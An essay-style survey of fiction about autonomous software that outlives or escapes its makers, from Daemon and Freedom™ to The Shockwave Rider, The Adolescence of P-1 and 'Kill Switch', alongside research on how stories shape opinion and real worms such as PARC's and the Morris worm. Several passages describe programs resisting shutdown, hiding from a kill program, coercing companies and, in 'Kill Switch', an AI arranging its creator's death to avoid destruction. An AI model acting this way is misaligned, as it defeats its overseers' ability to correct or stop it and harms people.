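# Fiction about software that outlives its creator, and its effect on public thinking about loss of control

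## What these stories are and how fiction could change opinion

Since the 1950s, some science fiction has described machines and programs that keep working after the people who built them have died, vanished or lost authority over them. In Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006), for example, the publication of a programmer's obituary triggers a program he had written. Commentators on artificial intelligence sometimes blame such fiction for the public's fears. Ed Finn, writing in the *New York Times*, called "killer robots" a dangerous way to think about AI, arguing that stories influence decisions about how these systems should operate. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young quoted him at Good Authority, a site where scholars write about politics for general readers, and asked whether the claim was true. Answering that question requires knowing which stories are at issue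 and how a story could change an opinion.

### Four terms

*Autonomous software* is a program that keeps choosing and carrying out actions without a person directing each step. It does not have to be intelligent or malicious.

A *daemon*, in computing, is a program that runs in the background and waits for an event. The entry *daemon* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives printing as an example. On an early operating system called ITS, a program that needed to print something wrote a file to a particular directory, and the file's arrival woke the daemon that did the printing. Whoever triggers a daemon need not know that it exists. Fernando Corbató's group at Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, began using the word around 1963, and its first daemon made automatic tape backups of the file system. Corbató is quoted in *daemons are not to be exorcised*, a thread on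 the Unix history mailing list TUHS, as tracing the name to Maxwell's demon, the imaginary agent in physics that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. He had never heard the popular story that the word is an acronym for "Disk And Execution Monitor" until a newspaper columnist asked him about it. Suarez's title fits the technical sense closely, since his program also lies dormant until something happens.

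A *worm* is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without needing a host file. *Loss of control* means that the people responsible for a system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Daemons and autonomous software can be under control; an administrator can stop the printing daemon with one command. In these stories, nobody is left to give the command, or the command no longer works. *Orphaned system* is a convenient label for a fictional or real system still running after its maker has died, disappeared or given it up.

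### Three kinds of story

The theme is older than computers. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the creature outlives its maker, and in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), manufactured workers wipe out nearly all of humanity, including the people who run the factory. The later stories can be grouped by what has happened to the maker.

In some of these stories, the maker dies and leaves a plan. In *Daemon*, the best-known novel of this kind, a programmer foresees his death and builds a system to act after it. The system still carries out a human intention, but nobody can argue with the person who had it.

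In other stories, the society that made the machines is gone and the machines keep running. Ray Bradbury's *There Will Come Soft Rains* (1950) follows an automated house in California through its last day, some days after a nuclear war has killed the family that lived there. The original magazine version is set in 1985, and the version in *The Martian Chronicles* on 4 August 2026. The stove cooks eight eggs and sixteen slices of bacon, and a metal wedge later scrapes them into the sink. Small robots clean the floors. On the scorched west wall, patches of unburned paint show where a man, a woman, two children and a ball were when the bomb exploded. The family's starving dog gets in because the front door still recognises its voice, then dies outside the kitchen while the stove makes pancakes. The robots later put its body in the incinerator. Bradbury compares the house to an altar: "the gods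 had gone away, and the ritual of the religion continued senselessly."

No machine in the story malfunctions or rebels, but the house's routines contribute to its destruction. At ten in the evening a falling branch breaks a window, cleaning solvent spills on the stove, and the house catches fire. The sprinklers work until the reserve water runs out, because the house has spent days filling baths and washing dishes for people who are dead. A living owner would have turned the taps off. This is loss of control in the sense defined above, caused by neglect alone.

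*Forbidden Planet* (1956) is a more violent case. An alien species, the Krell, built an underground machine of about 33,000 cubic kilometres that could turn thoughts into physical things anywhere on their planet. They overlooked that it would give their unconscious wishes the same power as their conscious ones, and the entire species died in a single night. When a human expedition arrives 200,000 years later, the reactors are still running. One of its scientists, Morbius, has enlarged his mind with Krell equipment, and his unconscious anger now drives the machine to kill his colleagues without his knowledge. The film doesn't fit this group perfectly, because the Krell lost control before they died out. But no Krell are left to consult by the time the plot starts, and the characters end the danger by blowing up the planet.

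In the most famous stories, the maker is still alive but has lost control of the machine. Examples are Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films, and HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). In both cases, people with the right to give orders are present and give them, but the machine does not comply.

This difference in fame limits what the research can show. Carpenter and Young measured their respondents' exposure to fiction by asking about hit Hollywood films and franchises, several of which featured killer robots. Other researchers ask only how often a person watches science fiction. Neither question identifies people who have read Suarez or Bradbury. An effect found for "AI fiction" may therefore not hold for stories about dead programmers or abandoned houses, and there is some reason to expect the effects to differ. Bradbury's house attacks nobody, unlike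 the machine in *Terminator*, so a reader could finish the story worried about unattended computers but not hostile ones.

### How a story could reach an opinion

The simplest way fiction could change opinion is by supplying words and images that people then use for real things. Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and news outlets have illustrated articles on the treaty with a robot from the *Terminator* films. Bradbury's house is used in a similar but gentler way. On 5 August 2026, the day after the story's date, the presenters of NPR's *Today is the day after Ray Bradbury's post-apocalyptic world* (2026) said with relief that smart speakers and Wi-Fi thermostats were not yet humanity's only legacy. Such borrowing shows that a story is familiar, but not whether it has changed what anyone thinks.

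Words may also carry a *frame*, which is a way of presenting an issue that makes some aspects prominent and so suggests how to judge it. The phrase "killer robot" emphasizes the killing and leaves out the chain of command. The frame closest to these stories is the *Pandora's box frame*, which presents a technology as impossible to contain once released. A journalist who introduces a new program by asking whether anyone could ever recall it makes containment the main issue, ahead of who profits from the program or whether it works.

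*Cultivation* is slower. George Gerbner and Larry Gross proposed in the 1970s that long exposure to one kind of media gradually shifts beliefs about the real world. They had television as a whole in mind, and later researchers applied the idea to single genres, including science fiction. Someone who has spent twenty years watching films in which computers turn on their crews might come to think this fairly likely, without being able to name a film that persuaded them. But the shift may not always be toward fear. David Kirby, who studies science in the cinema, argues that even a frightening film can advertise a technology. His example is *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film that stirred up enthusiasm for virtual reality.

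Melanie Green and Timothy Brock use the term *narrative transportation* for absorption in a story. This absorption is thought to make readers and viewers more open to the story's claims, partly because they argue back less. Its depth matters more than the amount of exposure. A reader caught up in the manhunt in *Daemon*, for example, may not ask whether a program could really recruit its own staff.

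Two scholars of international relations, Daniel and Musgrave (2017), make the most ambitious proposal in *Synthetic experiences*. They think that audiences build a mental construction out of fictional material, a *synthetic experience*, which later affects judgment in much the way that memories and textbook knowledge do. This contradicts the common assumption that audiences keep the facts and discard the fiction. A synthetic experience can even displace better information, because a story makes an unprecedented event feel natural. Their main example is the thriller writer Tom Clancy. According to the passages that the journal's editor reproduced in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018), Ronald Reagan read Clancy's *Red Storm Rising*, a novel about a conventional war in Europe, to prepare for his Reykjavik summit with Mikhail Gorbachev. He then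 recommended it to Margaret Thatcher as an excellent picture of Soviet intentions and strategy.

Psychologists have since found some support for the idea that people remember fiction somewhat as they remember experience. Yang, Deffler and Marsh (2022) adapted standard measures of autobiographical memory to scenes from books and films, and found that memories of these scenes shared many properties with memories of real events. In a follow-up, *Imagine this*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 208 people to picture themselves in a pandemic and then say where the material had come from. People tested before the COVID-19 lockdown reported drawing on fiction, while those tested after it began reported drawing on their own lives. A second study, with 248 people and a range of situations such as being stuck in a lift, found the same pattern. Few members of the public have ever been responsible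 for autonomous software that they could not stop, so by this reasoning a film would supply much of what they imagine when asked about it, though this is an inference. The participants also identified their own sources, which people may do badly, and imagining a scene is not the same as holding a view on policy.

The five routes are compatible, but they would produce different evidence. If fiction changes opinion through borrowed words or frames, then changing the wording of a question should immediately change the answers. Cultivation would show up only over years and would be nearly invisible in a half-hour experiment. If transportation matters, absorbed viewers should change their opinions more than bored viewers of the same film. If synthetic experience matters, fiction should have the most influence on people with no first-hand knowledge of the subject, and that influence should fade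 as they acquire some.

### What would count as evidence of influence

A documented statement by the person influenced is the most direct evidence, but it has to be read with some suspicion. In Congress, Senator Dan Quayle quoted Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* in support of anti-satellite weapons, and a congressman defending a shipping bill thought the novel probably had more impact than any charts he could assemble. But a politician may use a bestseller to justify a position he already holds. Daniel and Musgrave allow for this, and put weight on what policymakers said without a mass audience, as when Reagan recommended the book to Thatcher. That recommendation is on record, but the claim that the book gave Reagan some of the confidence to propose abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik is a later scholar's interpretation.

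Valerie Hudson, who studies how governments make foreign policy, pressed the point in *Popular Culture Matters* (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019), a symposium on the article. People know many stories, which often contradict each other, so collecting public admissions of influence seemed to her an inadequate method. She also distinguished Reagan's enjoyment of Clancy from Clancy's influence on the administration. To influence the administration, the novels had to be a reference that officials could expect their colleagues to recognise, since an allusion persuades nobody who misses it. Daniel and Musgrave answered that they had deliberately chosen a hard case, senior officials dealing with national survival, where sceptics would least expect a novel to matter. They agreed that the next step was to measure the size of such effects, including through experiments. Hudson's argument about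 method is stronger, but it limits how far one can generalise from an admission and casts much less doubt on whether a particular admission is true.

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of a story from the effects of everything else people have watched or read. Researchers assign participants by chance to see one story or wording rather than another. Other influences should then balance out between the groups, so a difference in their answers can be attributed to what they were shown. But most experiments test the effect of a paragraph or a film clip only a few minutes later, so a null result does not rule out a change that takes twenty years.

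Survey correlation is the weakest of the three. If people who watch more science fiction also worry more about autonomous machines, the films may have worried them, worried people may seek out the films, or age, sex or schooling may account for both. Events can also prompt both the fiction and the worry. Bradbury said he wrote his story after seeing a photograph of a wall in Hiroshima with the shadows of the dead on it, and the same photograph could frighten someone who never read the story. Statistical controls help with the causes that researchers think to measure.

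Carpenter and Young's survey of 1,000 Americans includes both an experiment and a correlation. To test whether a reminder of science fiction changes people's answers, they asked half of the sample about films before asking about weapons, and the other half about weapons first. They also found a link between heavy viewing of the films and opposition to the weapons, but this is a correlation because people chose for themselves how many of the films to watch.

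Finn's sentence about stories and decisions may be correct, but it is only an assertion and meets none of these standards. An author's purpose does not meet them either. Bradbury told NPR in 2004, "I make warnings, but I don't predict a cataclysm," which is good evidence of what he was trying to do to his readers, but not of whether he succeeded.

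## Daemon and Freedom™: how the dead programmer's system works

*Daemon* and its sequel *Freedom™* (2010) tell one story about Matthew Sobol, the 34-year-old head of the computer game company CyberStorm Entertainment, who dies of brain cancer and leaves behind a network of programs. The programs mostly commit crimes in the first book, but by the end of the second they help to run towns.

### From the obituary to the darknet

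Sobol's obituary sets off the system in two stages. Suarez told Publishers Weekly in October 2008 that a program scanning the internet detects the death and then activates a much larger set of programs, which together make up the Daemon.

The Daemon first kills Joseph Pavlos and Chopra Singh, two CyberStorm programmers who had worked on it without knowing its purpose. Both could have told the police how it was built. Peter Sebeck, a Ventura County sheriff's detective, investigates and learns that newspaper headlines can activate the Daemon, which "throws switches that electrocute and decapitate," in the words of a Kirkus review reprinted by the bookseller Mighty Ape.

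The police and the FBI then try to enter Sobol's mansion in Thousand Oaks, California. A driverless Hummer attacks them and the sprinklers spray gasoline. Dozens of officers die, according to the political theorist Kevin Carson's 2010 review of both novels, which is on the P2P Foundation's page about *Daemon*. Roy Merritt, an FBI agent who has lost his entire team, gets inside and accidentally sets off a bomb that levels the house. The Daemon runs on other people's computers, and Merritt had already realised that the house was a decoy. It looked like the place to shut the system down because its basement held a large bank of servers.

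After the siege, the Daemon works more quietly. Tens of millions of dollars have already left Sobol's accounts for banks abroad, along with money that he borrowed in his last months. Altered records and slanted news reports, some of them by a recruited television reporter, make Sebeck look like a swindler who invented the Daemon to profit from a fall in CyberStorm's share price. A court sentences him to death, and most people conclude that the Daemon was a hoax. (It later fakes his execution and sends him on a mission.)

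Meanwhile, worms infiltrate thousands of companies. In a video, Sobol tells the executives that the Daemon now controls their computers, that business will go on as before, and that the Daemon will erase the company's data if they contact the authorities. Companies that accept these terms pay a small percentage of their revenue, and those that refuse lose their data and backups, according to the review in *The Cybersecurity Canon* (2014), a series by the security company Palo Alto Networks on books that security professionals should read.

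The Daemon also relies on people to drive, build and kill. It finds some of them through hidden tests in Sobol's online games, which select players by skill and personality. Brian Gragg, an identity thief, solves a secret level, passes a further test outside the game and becomes the Daemon's first operative, under the name Loki. Charles Mosely, a convicted killer, is recruited differently. Someone or something changes his prison file, and he is soon free with a new identity. He works as an enforcer, and in return the Daemon's agents find and raise his missing son.

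The recruits communicate over a private network, the *darknet*. They wear glasses that lay a virtual world over the real one, so each member can see the others' names, ranks and reputations. Members rise through two hundred levels by completing tasks, much as players do in Sobol's games, and their level determines what they can do on the network. Some of the early tasks go to machine shops, which convert cars and motorcycles into driverless weapons. The first novel covers about fourteen months, according to Mal Warwick on Books.

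### Event, rule, action

One character calls the Daemon "a narrow AI scripting application". *Narrow AI* is software that handles one limited kind of task, unlike a *general* intelligence, which could work on any problem a person can. In a 2011 interview about *Daemon* with Frank Rieger for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine*, Suarez similarly described the program as a logic tree with three goals: infect corporate networks, attract human followers, and manage what those followers do. The program sets a task, attaches a reward or a threat, and scans public newsfeeds to check whether anyone has completed it. Suarez said it never understands the events it monitors.

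Nearly everything in the plot follows the same pattern. An event appears in data the Daemon can read, a rule links it to a response, and a machine or a person carries out the response.

An executive who has watched Sobol's video might decide to call the FBI. The call is the event, and the Daemon has a good chance of detecting it because it controls the company's computers and has recruited discontented employees there. The rule is that any contact with the authorities leads to erasure. The action is to delete the company's files, which an ordinary script can do, and it does not depend on what the executive said or whether the FBI believed him. Sobol did the difficult thinking before he died, when he worked out what a company would most fear losing, and the executive has to judge whether to risk it.

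M. A. Orthofer's 2013 review of *Daemon* for the Complete Review quotes a character who has played many of Sobol's games and thinks his AI succeeds because "it doesn't anticipate you -- it manipulates you." This describes well how the design lets the program work with less intelligence. Predicting every move by an opponent would take an enormous number of rules, but a program that can first reduce the opponent's options to two needs only two rules.

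People supply most of the rest of the system. When Rieger suggested that it was far beyond what programmers could build, Suarez replied that an incremental advance would be enough, since crowd-sourcing already existed. Sobol wrote the first tasks, but members who rise in rank issue their own tasks and extend the logic tree. The Daemon judges their work by other members' votes. Suarez said that by the time the Daemon has millions of followers, it is no longer what Sobol designed. The literary scholar Christian Giguère likewise argues in *A New Hegemonic Hope* (2013) that the Daemon "has no subjective presence". He quotes Loki telling a government agent that its network only reflects the people in it.

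Some scenes are harder to explain as a long list of scripts. The Daemon questions Mosely and decides he is fit to serve. Heinrich Boerner, a computer-controlled Nazi officer from one of the games, offers Loki an alliance and negotiates the terms. The driverless vehicles pursue people and fight in places nobody has mapped for them. None of this strictly requires general intelligence, but it would have required much better speech and vision software than anyone had in 2006.

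The Daemon also looks cleverer than its design because the reader rarely sees it fail. Suarez told Rieger that he had written scenes in which it made errors or left a follower stuck in a hopeless loop. He thought these scenes were accurate but cut them because they slowed the story.

### How the system becomes a government

*Freedom™* opens with more killing as the Daemon targets dozens of financiers. Armed motorcycles fight their way into a billionaire's compound and hack him to death in his safe room. The darknet's first few thousand members were largely misfits and sociopaths, but millions of ordinary people now join because it offers them a better life. They form *holons*, local communities that produce most of their own food, energy and equipment. One farmer near Greeley, Iowa, raises cattle on prairie grass, stores power from two wind turbines, and gets his tools and printed electronics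 from workshops in town.

The system that directed the killers takes on the functions of a state. The payments from companies work as a tax. When a seed company sues Hank Fossen, a farmer, his daughter promises that the case will go away because the family now has "level 4 legal protection". Mercenaries attack Greeley, and the members organise its defence through the network. The network also has a kind of criminal justice. Loki, by now a level 56 sorcerer, kills civilians while storming the enemy's headquarters. Other members give him so many bad ratings that an avatar of Merritt, whom the network has made into a folk hero since his death, reduces him to level 10, and he loses most of his weapons as a result.

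Members can check each other's power, but they had no say in founding the system, and the financiers got no trial. Sobol left open whether people would be freed from the Daemon, and Sebeck's mission is to show whether they deserve to be. At the end, Sobol's avatar offers to give up the Daemon's power. Hibbert (2012) writes in *Daemon & Freedom* that by then the governments opposing the Daemon have behaved so ruthlessly that a representative of the people it protects asks it to continue. That representative is Sebeck, whom the Daemon chose against his will. It is a separate question whether anyone has lost control of a system that did what its maker intended.

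Suarez planned the change in the reader's sympathies from the start. He told Time in *An Interview with Daniel Suarez* that he wanted people to first see a horrible villain and then, in the second book, ask whether worse villains were already running the world. He does this partly through the choice of victims. In the first book the Daemon's agents murder thousands of spammers and destroy the child pornography trade. Carson found the spammers' deaths gratifying, and a review on the website Fourmilab in August 2010 suggested that many people with full inboxes would consider them justified.

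The other way is to make the Daemon's enemies worse. The most prominent, a military contractor known only as the Major, kills Merritt and, in the sequel, tortures and mutilates Loki. His allies plan to let the Daemon destroy most of the world's corporations while they protect their own assets, then seize power in the chaos. The Daemon can look like the lesser evil compared with them, because it murders people but also supports family farms.

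The moral argument depends on the claim by Sobol's avatar that global capitalism would have collapsed and killed billions of people if the Daemon hadn't taken over first. If so, the officers who died at the mansion were sacrificed to save many more people. But this forecast comes from the murderer himself, and the reader can't check it.

Critics disagreed about how well the change works. The reviewer for Palo Alto Networks thought the new society was much better than the old one. Hibbert found the story interesting but struggled with several scenes he called misogynistic and sadistic. SF Encyclopedia's *Suarez, Daniel* still gives Sobol's motive as a long-planned revenge on humanity, and io9's *Man Versus Killer Machine In Daemon* described the first novel the same way. That fits the opening of *Daemon* better than the end of *Freedom™*, where Sobol turns out to have wanted a successor to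 the existing order. Someone who read only the first book, or only heard its premise, would remember a story that is simpler and more frightening than the full one.

### Four assumptions that carry the plot

The Palo Alto Networks reviewer had to suspend disbelief because Sobol apparently anticipates every major response over three years and his countermeasures all work. Fourmilab's reviewer objected that games companies test an online game extensively with players before releasing it, whereas much of Sobol's system has never run at full scale before the day it has to work. In answer to Rieger, Suarez said that the Daemon has no central core, so a failure may be fatal to one thread or one follower without affecting the rest.

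This answer is reasonable for local errors, but it doesn't help with a mistake in a rule that every copy shares, such as one that misreads a common kind of headline. The plot does reduce how much Sobol has to predict, as in the ultimatum to the companies. In *Freedom™*, he has planted an apparent flaw in the code as bait, and his enemies build their plan around it. He only had to guess that someone would eventually look for a weakness.

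*Nobody finds the code early.* This is fairly plausible before the activation, because Sobol divided the work among programmers who never saw the whole, and a program waiting for an obituary does very little that an administrator would notice. Secrecy is much harder to believe after the activation. By then thousands of companies are infected, and a security researcher who works for none of them could publish his findings without losing any data.

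The novel gets around this by having the government discover the Daemon early but conceal it. Natalie Philips, a codebreaker at the National Security Agency, tells her colleagues that the Daemon is probably a distributed program with thousands of copies of each part. The government later becomes certain that the Daemon is real and Sebeck innocent, but executes him anyway and keeps to the hoax story, partly to protect the infected companies. The plot depends on everyone who knows having a reason to stay silent. This is plausible for a few agencies and boards of directors, but becomes less likely with each additional company.

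The Daemon's recruits obey because it selects people who are likely to cooperate, pays them well and can have them killed. Fourmilab's reviewer pointed to the effort talented players already put into online games for virtual credits, and doubted that there would be a shortage of volunteers if the rewards were real. Palo Alto Networks cited a January 2014 battle in the game *Eve Online*, in which an estimated 5,000 or more players took part and lost spacecraft worth over $200,000 in real money. The battle shows that players will plan and cooperate on a large scale, but not that they would kill for points.

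The Daemon also has trouble checking its members' work. It doesn't understand events, so it has to rely on newsfeeds and other members, and either could mislead it. Suarez uses this weakness in the plot when the Major recruits homeless teenagers to penetrate the darknet and later steals Loki's identity.

*Companies pay instead of rebuilding.* This is believable for a single company, which can either give up a small share of its revenue or lose all its records. Sobol also promises that companies that cooperate will take customers from those that don't. Many refuse anyway, and the Daemon destroys them, which makes the threat more convincing to the others. But the threat works only if the Daemon can reach every backup. A company with recent backup tapes in a vault could switch everything off and start again, unless an employee had already destroyed the tapes. Suarez uses disgruntled insiders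 to solve this problem, assuming that there are enough of them, in the right departments, at thousands of firms.

### From rejected manuscript to bestseller

Suarez designed database systems for large companies. He began writing in 2002, and by early 2004 he had 1,135 pages. He restructured the manuscript and split it in two because, he told Time, nobody would buy a self-published book of that length. He finished the first half in 2004, according to *Book Review*, a post on Hugh Howey's website from shortly before the Dutton edition. Suarez then spent about a year looking for an agent. In *Carsten Kuhr Interviews Daniel Suarez* (2015), he recalled that agents repeatedly told him the book was "too technical" for a general audience.

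Daniel Suarez self-published *Daemon* in December 2006 through Verdugo Press, a company he had set up, with copies printed on demand. He used the pen name Leinad Zeraus, his first and last names each spelled backwards. He has said he chose it because hundreds of people on the web shared his real name, while the reversed one let him fill the first ten pages of Google results. He also didn't want clients to know that the consultant working on their network was writing a novel about hacking.

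At first Suarez sold a few dozen copies of *Daemon* a month. He and his wife approached influential bloggers and technology experts, and readers in the industry spread the word. In *prepare for the daemon* (2009), one of them describes finding the book at the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that promotes long-term thinking, and how early supporters then recommended it on blogs and microblogs. Wired published a feature in April 2008. Sales rose, and agents and publishers began to contact Suarez. Dutton reissued *Daemon* under his real name in January 2009, and it reached the *New York Times* bestseller list that year. *Freedom™* followed on 7 January 2010. Suarez had to revise his plans for it because some events he had thought outlandish, such as bank collapses, had since happened.

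Reviewers mostly liked *Daemon*, the first book. Publishers Weekly gave it a starred review, and the magazine's critic called it a perfect gift for a computer enthusiast. Fourmilab's reviewer found the plot implausible but praised the technical detail, and noticed only a few mistakes, such as a character running the design program AutoCAD on a Unix workstation. Orthofer was less enthusiastic. He gave the book a B and found the characters thin, but liked that it avoided the most predictable outcomes.

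Paramount optioned the novel, with Walter Parkes and Laurie MacDonald as producers, but the film never got far. Parkes had worked on *WarGames* (1983), in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war. A blogger who had promoted the book called the match "poetic in the extreme" in *Daemon is about to be a bestseller* (2009). The option appears to have lapsed in December 2012. Suarez told Kuhr in 2015 that he had recently regained the rights to both novels and was trying to have them adapted for television.

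### What Suarez says the books are about

Suarez traces the idea to his job. He noticed that a thousand people were following instructions from an algorithm he was working on, and realised that someone who put bots in the right places could do a great deal without anyone noticing. He was also worried that companies were connecting all their systems to each other. He told Time that he had thought of writing a white paper but didn't expect anyone to read it.

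In the same interview he said the theme was unintended consequences. Efficient systems are fragile because they contain single points whose failure brings down everything else. They also need fewer people to run them, which he thinks is bad for democracy. He would like regions to depend less on distant suppliers, which is roughly what the holons do, but he was uneasy when the interviewer compared the darknet to the utopian communities of the nineteenth century. Some readers had asked whether he wanted them to build the Daemon, but he said, "This is not a how-to manual."

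He has been fairly consistent since. He described his novels to Kuhr as "spotting icebergs", and said that he was optimistic about technology but opposed to unaccountable power. In TWiT's *Daniel Suarez* (2026), an interview with the broadcaster Leo Laporte, he was still discussing the risk of concentrating power in a few centralised technologies. In these explanations he says little about superintelligent machines and focuses on the people who own simple programs and the people who have to live with those programs.

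Suarez made this case at greatest length on 8 August 2008, in his Long Now Foundation talk "Daemon: Bot-Mediated Reality". According to the summary by Saffo (2008), *Daniel Suarez, "Daemon"*, he argued that bots, such as the program that calculates a mortgage applicant's credit score, had already begun to take over, and that people should forget about robots like HAL. A member of the audience took the same point from the talk, writing in *Weak AI Will Win* that people could lose control long before any machine became conscious. Suarez compared bots to parasites, which don't have to be intelligent to be dangerous. He also predicted that bots would make up most internet users by 2010.

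He mainly feared that automation would let a small group run society while everyone else lost the ability to make decisions that mattered. As a remedy, he proposed a new, encrypted network that only verified humans could enter, with a few tame bots to help them. He called it a darknet, as in the novels, though there the Daemon builds it.

According to the foundation's page on the *Daemon* talk, he also thought the worst case would be for the controls over the bots to disappear. His example was a company whose bot has a single password, and the only employee who knows it dies. Unlike Sobol, the employee has planned nothing, and the bot keeps following its last instructions.

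## How fictional programs stay running without their makers

Suarez's bot with the lost password keeps running by accident. Most programs in fiction face more opposition, and they survive it by copying themselves across a network, killing the person who could shut them down, running where everyone has forgotten them, or carrying out a plan that a dead founder paid for. Only two of the five works below, William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* and the *X-Files* episode "Kill Switch", have a founder who is dead for most of the plot.

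### Copying across a network

John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) takes place in an early 21st-century United States that depends on one computer network. Its hero, Nick Haflinger, has escaped from a secret government school and can give himself a new identity by dialling code into the network from a telephone. He shelters in a town that runs Hearing Aid, a confidential telephone service. The government can't listen to the calls because of a "tapeworm", a program made of a head and a chain of segments, which will scramble the network's traffic if anyone attacks it. But Haflinger has seen a large corporation backing up huge amounts of data, apparently in preparation for a network failure. The authorities would have little to fear from the tapeworm if they could restore everything afterwards, so he replaces it with one that nobody can remove without dismantling the network.

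Haflinger later releases a more ambitious worm, which publishes the government's secrets. If someone disables one of its segments, the worm sends out a duplicate head to collect a copy stored at another station. Haflinger says it will last "so long as the net exists." The government could kill the worm by giving up the network, but it needs the network to govern. The government instead orders a nuclear strike on the town, and Haflinger cancels the order through the military's own computers. He is alive and free at the end, but he no longer controls the worm. By his own account, he no longer knows everything in it and nobody can kill it.

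Within a few years, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) had built programs that survived in a similar way. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, took the name from Brunner and opened their article with Haflinger's boast. The novel doesn't seem to have given them the idea. They credited a colleague, S. Weyer, with pointing out the novel's relevance when they first experimented with programs that moved between machines. They had also compared such a program to the monster in the film *The Blob*, which grows by absorbing whatever it reaches. And they knew of earlier programs on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, including Creeper, which moved from computer to computer, and Reaper, which searched for copies of Creeper and logged them out.

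PARC had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network, and many of them only ran memory tests at night. Each worm consisted of segments running on different machines. To add a segment, an existing one queried computers in turn until it found an idle one, then signaled it to restart over the network and sent it a copy of the worm to load. The segments regularly exchanged status reports. If one stopped reporting for long enough, the rest treated it as failed, removed it from their lists and assigned one machine to find a replacement.

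The number of messages rose quickly as a worm grew. In a worm with *n* segments, each segment reported to all the others, so one round of reports took *n*(*n* − 1) messages, or 6 for three machines and 9,900 for a hundred. Many of the worms used only three or four machines, which was enough to survive the loss of one. A segment could also treat a working machine as failed. If someone disconnected the repeater in the middle of the network cable, each half of a two-segment worm would start a replacement for the other, leaving two worms when the connection came back.

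One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of crashed computers. They suspected that one copy had become corrupted. Every machine that loaded it crashed, which left the worm short of a segment, so it moved on to the next machine. Restarting a computer helped only briefly because the worm soon took it over again, and some of the computers were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and had built in an emergency stop, a special packet that would halt every segment. The packet stopped the worm but left 100 dead machines around the building. They later added a "worm watcher", a separate program that could shrink or shut down any worm that grew past a set limit. After the test period the worms ran without a fault until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

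The PARC worms depended on idle machines and on the goodwill of the people who used them. The network could not force an Alto to restart, and a user could take a machine back at any time by rebooting it. To reassure their colleagues, Shoch and Hupp left out the code for writing to disk. Brunner's worm runs without anyone's permission, and Shoch and Hupp considered a program like his "quite beyond our current capabilities".

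They also recommended Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which the emergency stop fails. Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, writes a program in 1974 that breaks into IBM mainframes over telecommunications links. It copies itself into each one, along with whatever it has learned from failed attempts. The university detects the program and expels him. He then rents time on commercial computers and makes the program better at hiding. When it finally starts to spread, he sends a "killer" program after it. The original program stops responding, and he assumes it has been destroyed.

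Three years later the program contacts Burgess at work, having taken over almost every large computer in the country. He had designed it to avoid detection, then took its silence as proof that it was gone. Shoch and Hupp, by contrast, could walk round their building and check the machines. Ryan kills Burgess only near the end, when soldiers shoot their way into the program's main computer centre and Burgess tries to stop them from blowing it up. Months later his widow types the program's name on a terminal at Waterloo and gets an answer in Pig Latin.

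### Killing the maker

"Kill Switch", which Gibson wrote with Tom Maddox and Fox broadcast in February 1998, begins with the murder of a program's maker. Donald Gelman, a Silicon Valley legend, has created an artificial intelligence that runs on the internet, and he has been working on a virus to destroy it. The AI telephones several drug dealers and two US marshals and tells each that someone they want is at a particular diner. Gelman, who is there with his laptop, dies in the crossfire.

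The AI can still be stopped after its creator dies. His colleague Esther Nairn knows how it works, and the FBI agents Mulder and Scully find a disc containing the virus in his laptop. The Tor.com review *Reopening The X-Files* (2012) explains that an AI clever enough to arrange the shootout is very hard to beat in a single episode, so the script gives it two weaknesses. It is vulnerable to the virus, and it needs a central hub even though it can act anywhere on the internet. In Awards Daily's *X-Files Flashback*, the reviewer is amused that the hub is a seemingly abandoned trailer with a T3 connection, a fast leased line. Scully loads the disc to free Mulder from the trailer, Nairn uploads her mind, and a satellite weapon destroys the place. The final scene shows a similar trailer in Nebraska, with security cameras that still follow visitors.

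The Morris worm is a reason to doubt the plot's assumption that a program is in danger as long as its maker is alive. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the worm from MIT at 8:30 p.m. on 2 November 1988. It spread through VAX and Sun-3 computers running the Berkeley version of Unix. It exploited a bug in the finger daemon, which answered requests for information about a computer's users, and a flaw in a mail program. It also guessed passwords.

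Within hours Morris knew that his worm had gone wrong. He asked a friend to post anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the worm had disrupted the network so badly that the message reached most people too late to help. He understood the program better than anyone but could not stop it. Unlike Shoch and Hupp, he had not built in a stop packet, and the computers belonged to hundreds of institutions that had never agreed to run his experiment.

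Morris's worm normally checked whether a computer already had a copy, but an administrator could have faked the sign of an infection to keep it out. As a precaution, Morris had the worm ignore the check about one time in seven. This caused copies to pile up on the same machines, slowing them so much that administrators could hardly miss the worm. A rough estimate at the time was that it had infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue analyzed the worm and circulated fixes within days. Because it ran only in memory, restarting a repaired computer removed it permanently. Morris became the first person convicted of a felony under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

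### Being forgotten

In Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), expert hackers who call themselves warlocks meet in a virtual world. A newcomer known as the Mailman has been recruiting some of them with promises of real power, and federal agents force a warlock called Mr. Slippery to help hunt him down. According to the historian Janet Abbate, in *True Risks?*, Mr. Slippery and his ally Erythrina eventually discover that the Mailman is a runaway program from a military project. The National Security Agency had wanted a program that would protect government systems by living inside them and gradually growing more powerful, and someone left it running by mistake. Its escape didn't depend on anyone's death, and it never rebelled; one character remarks that it was "only doing what he had been designed to do."

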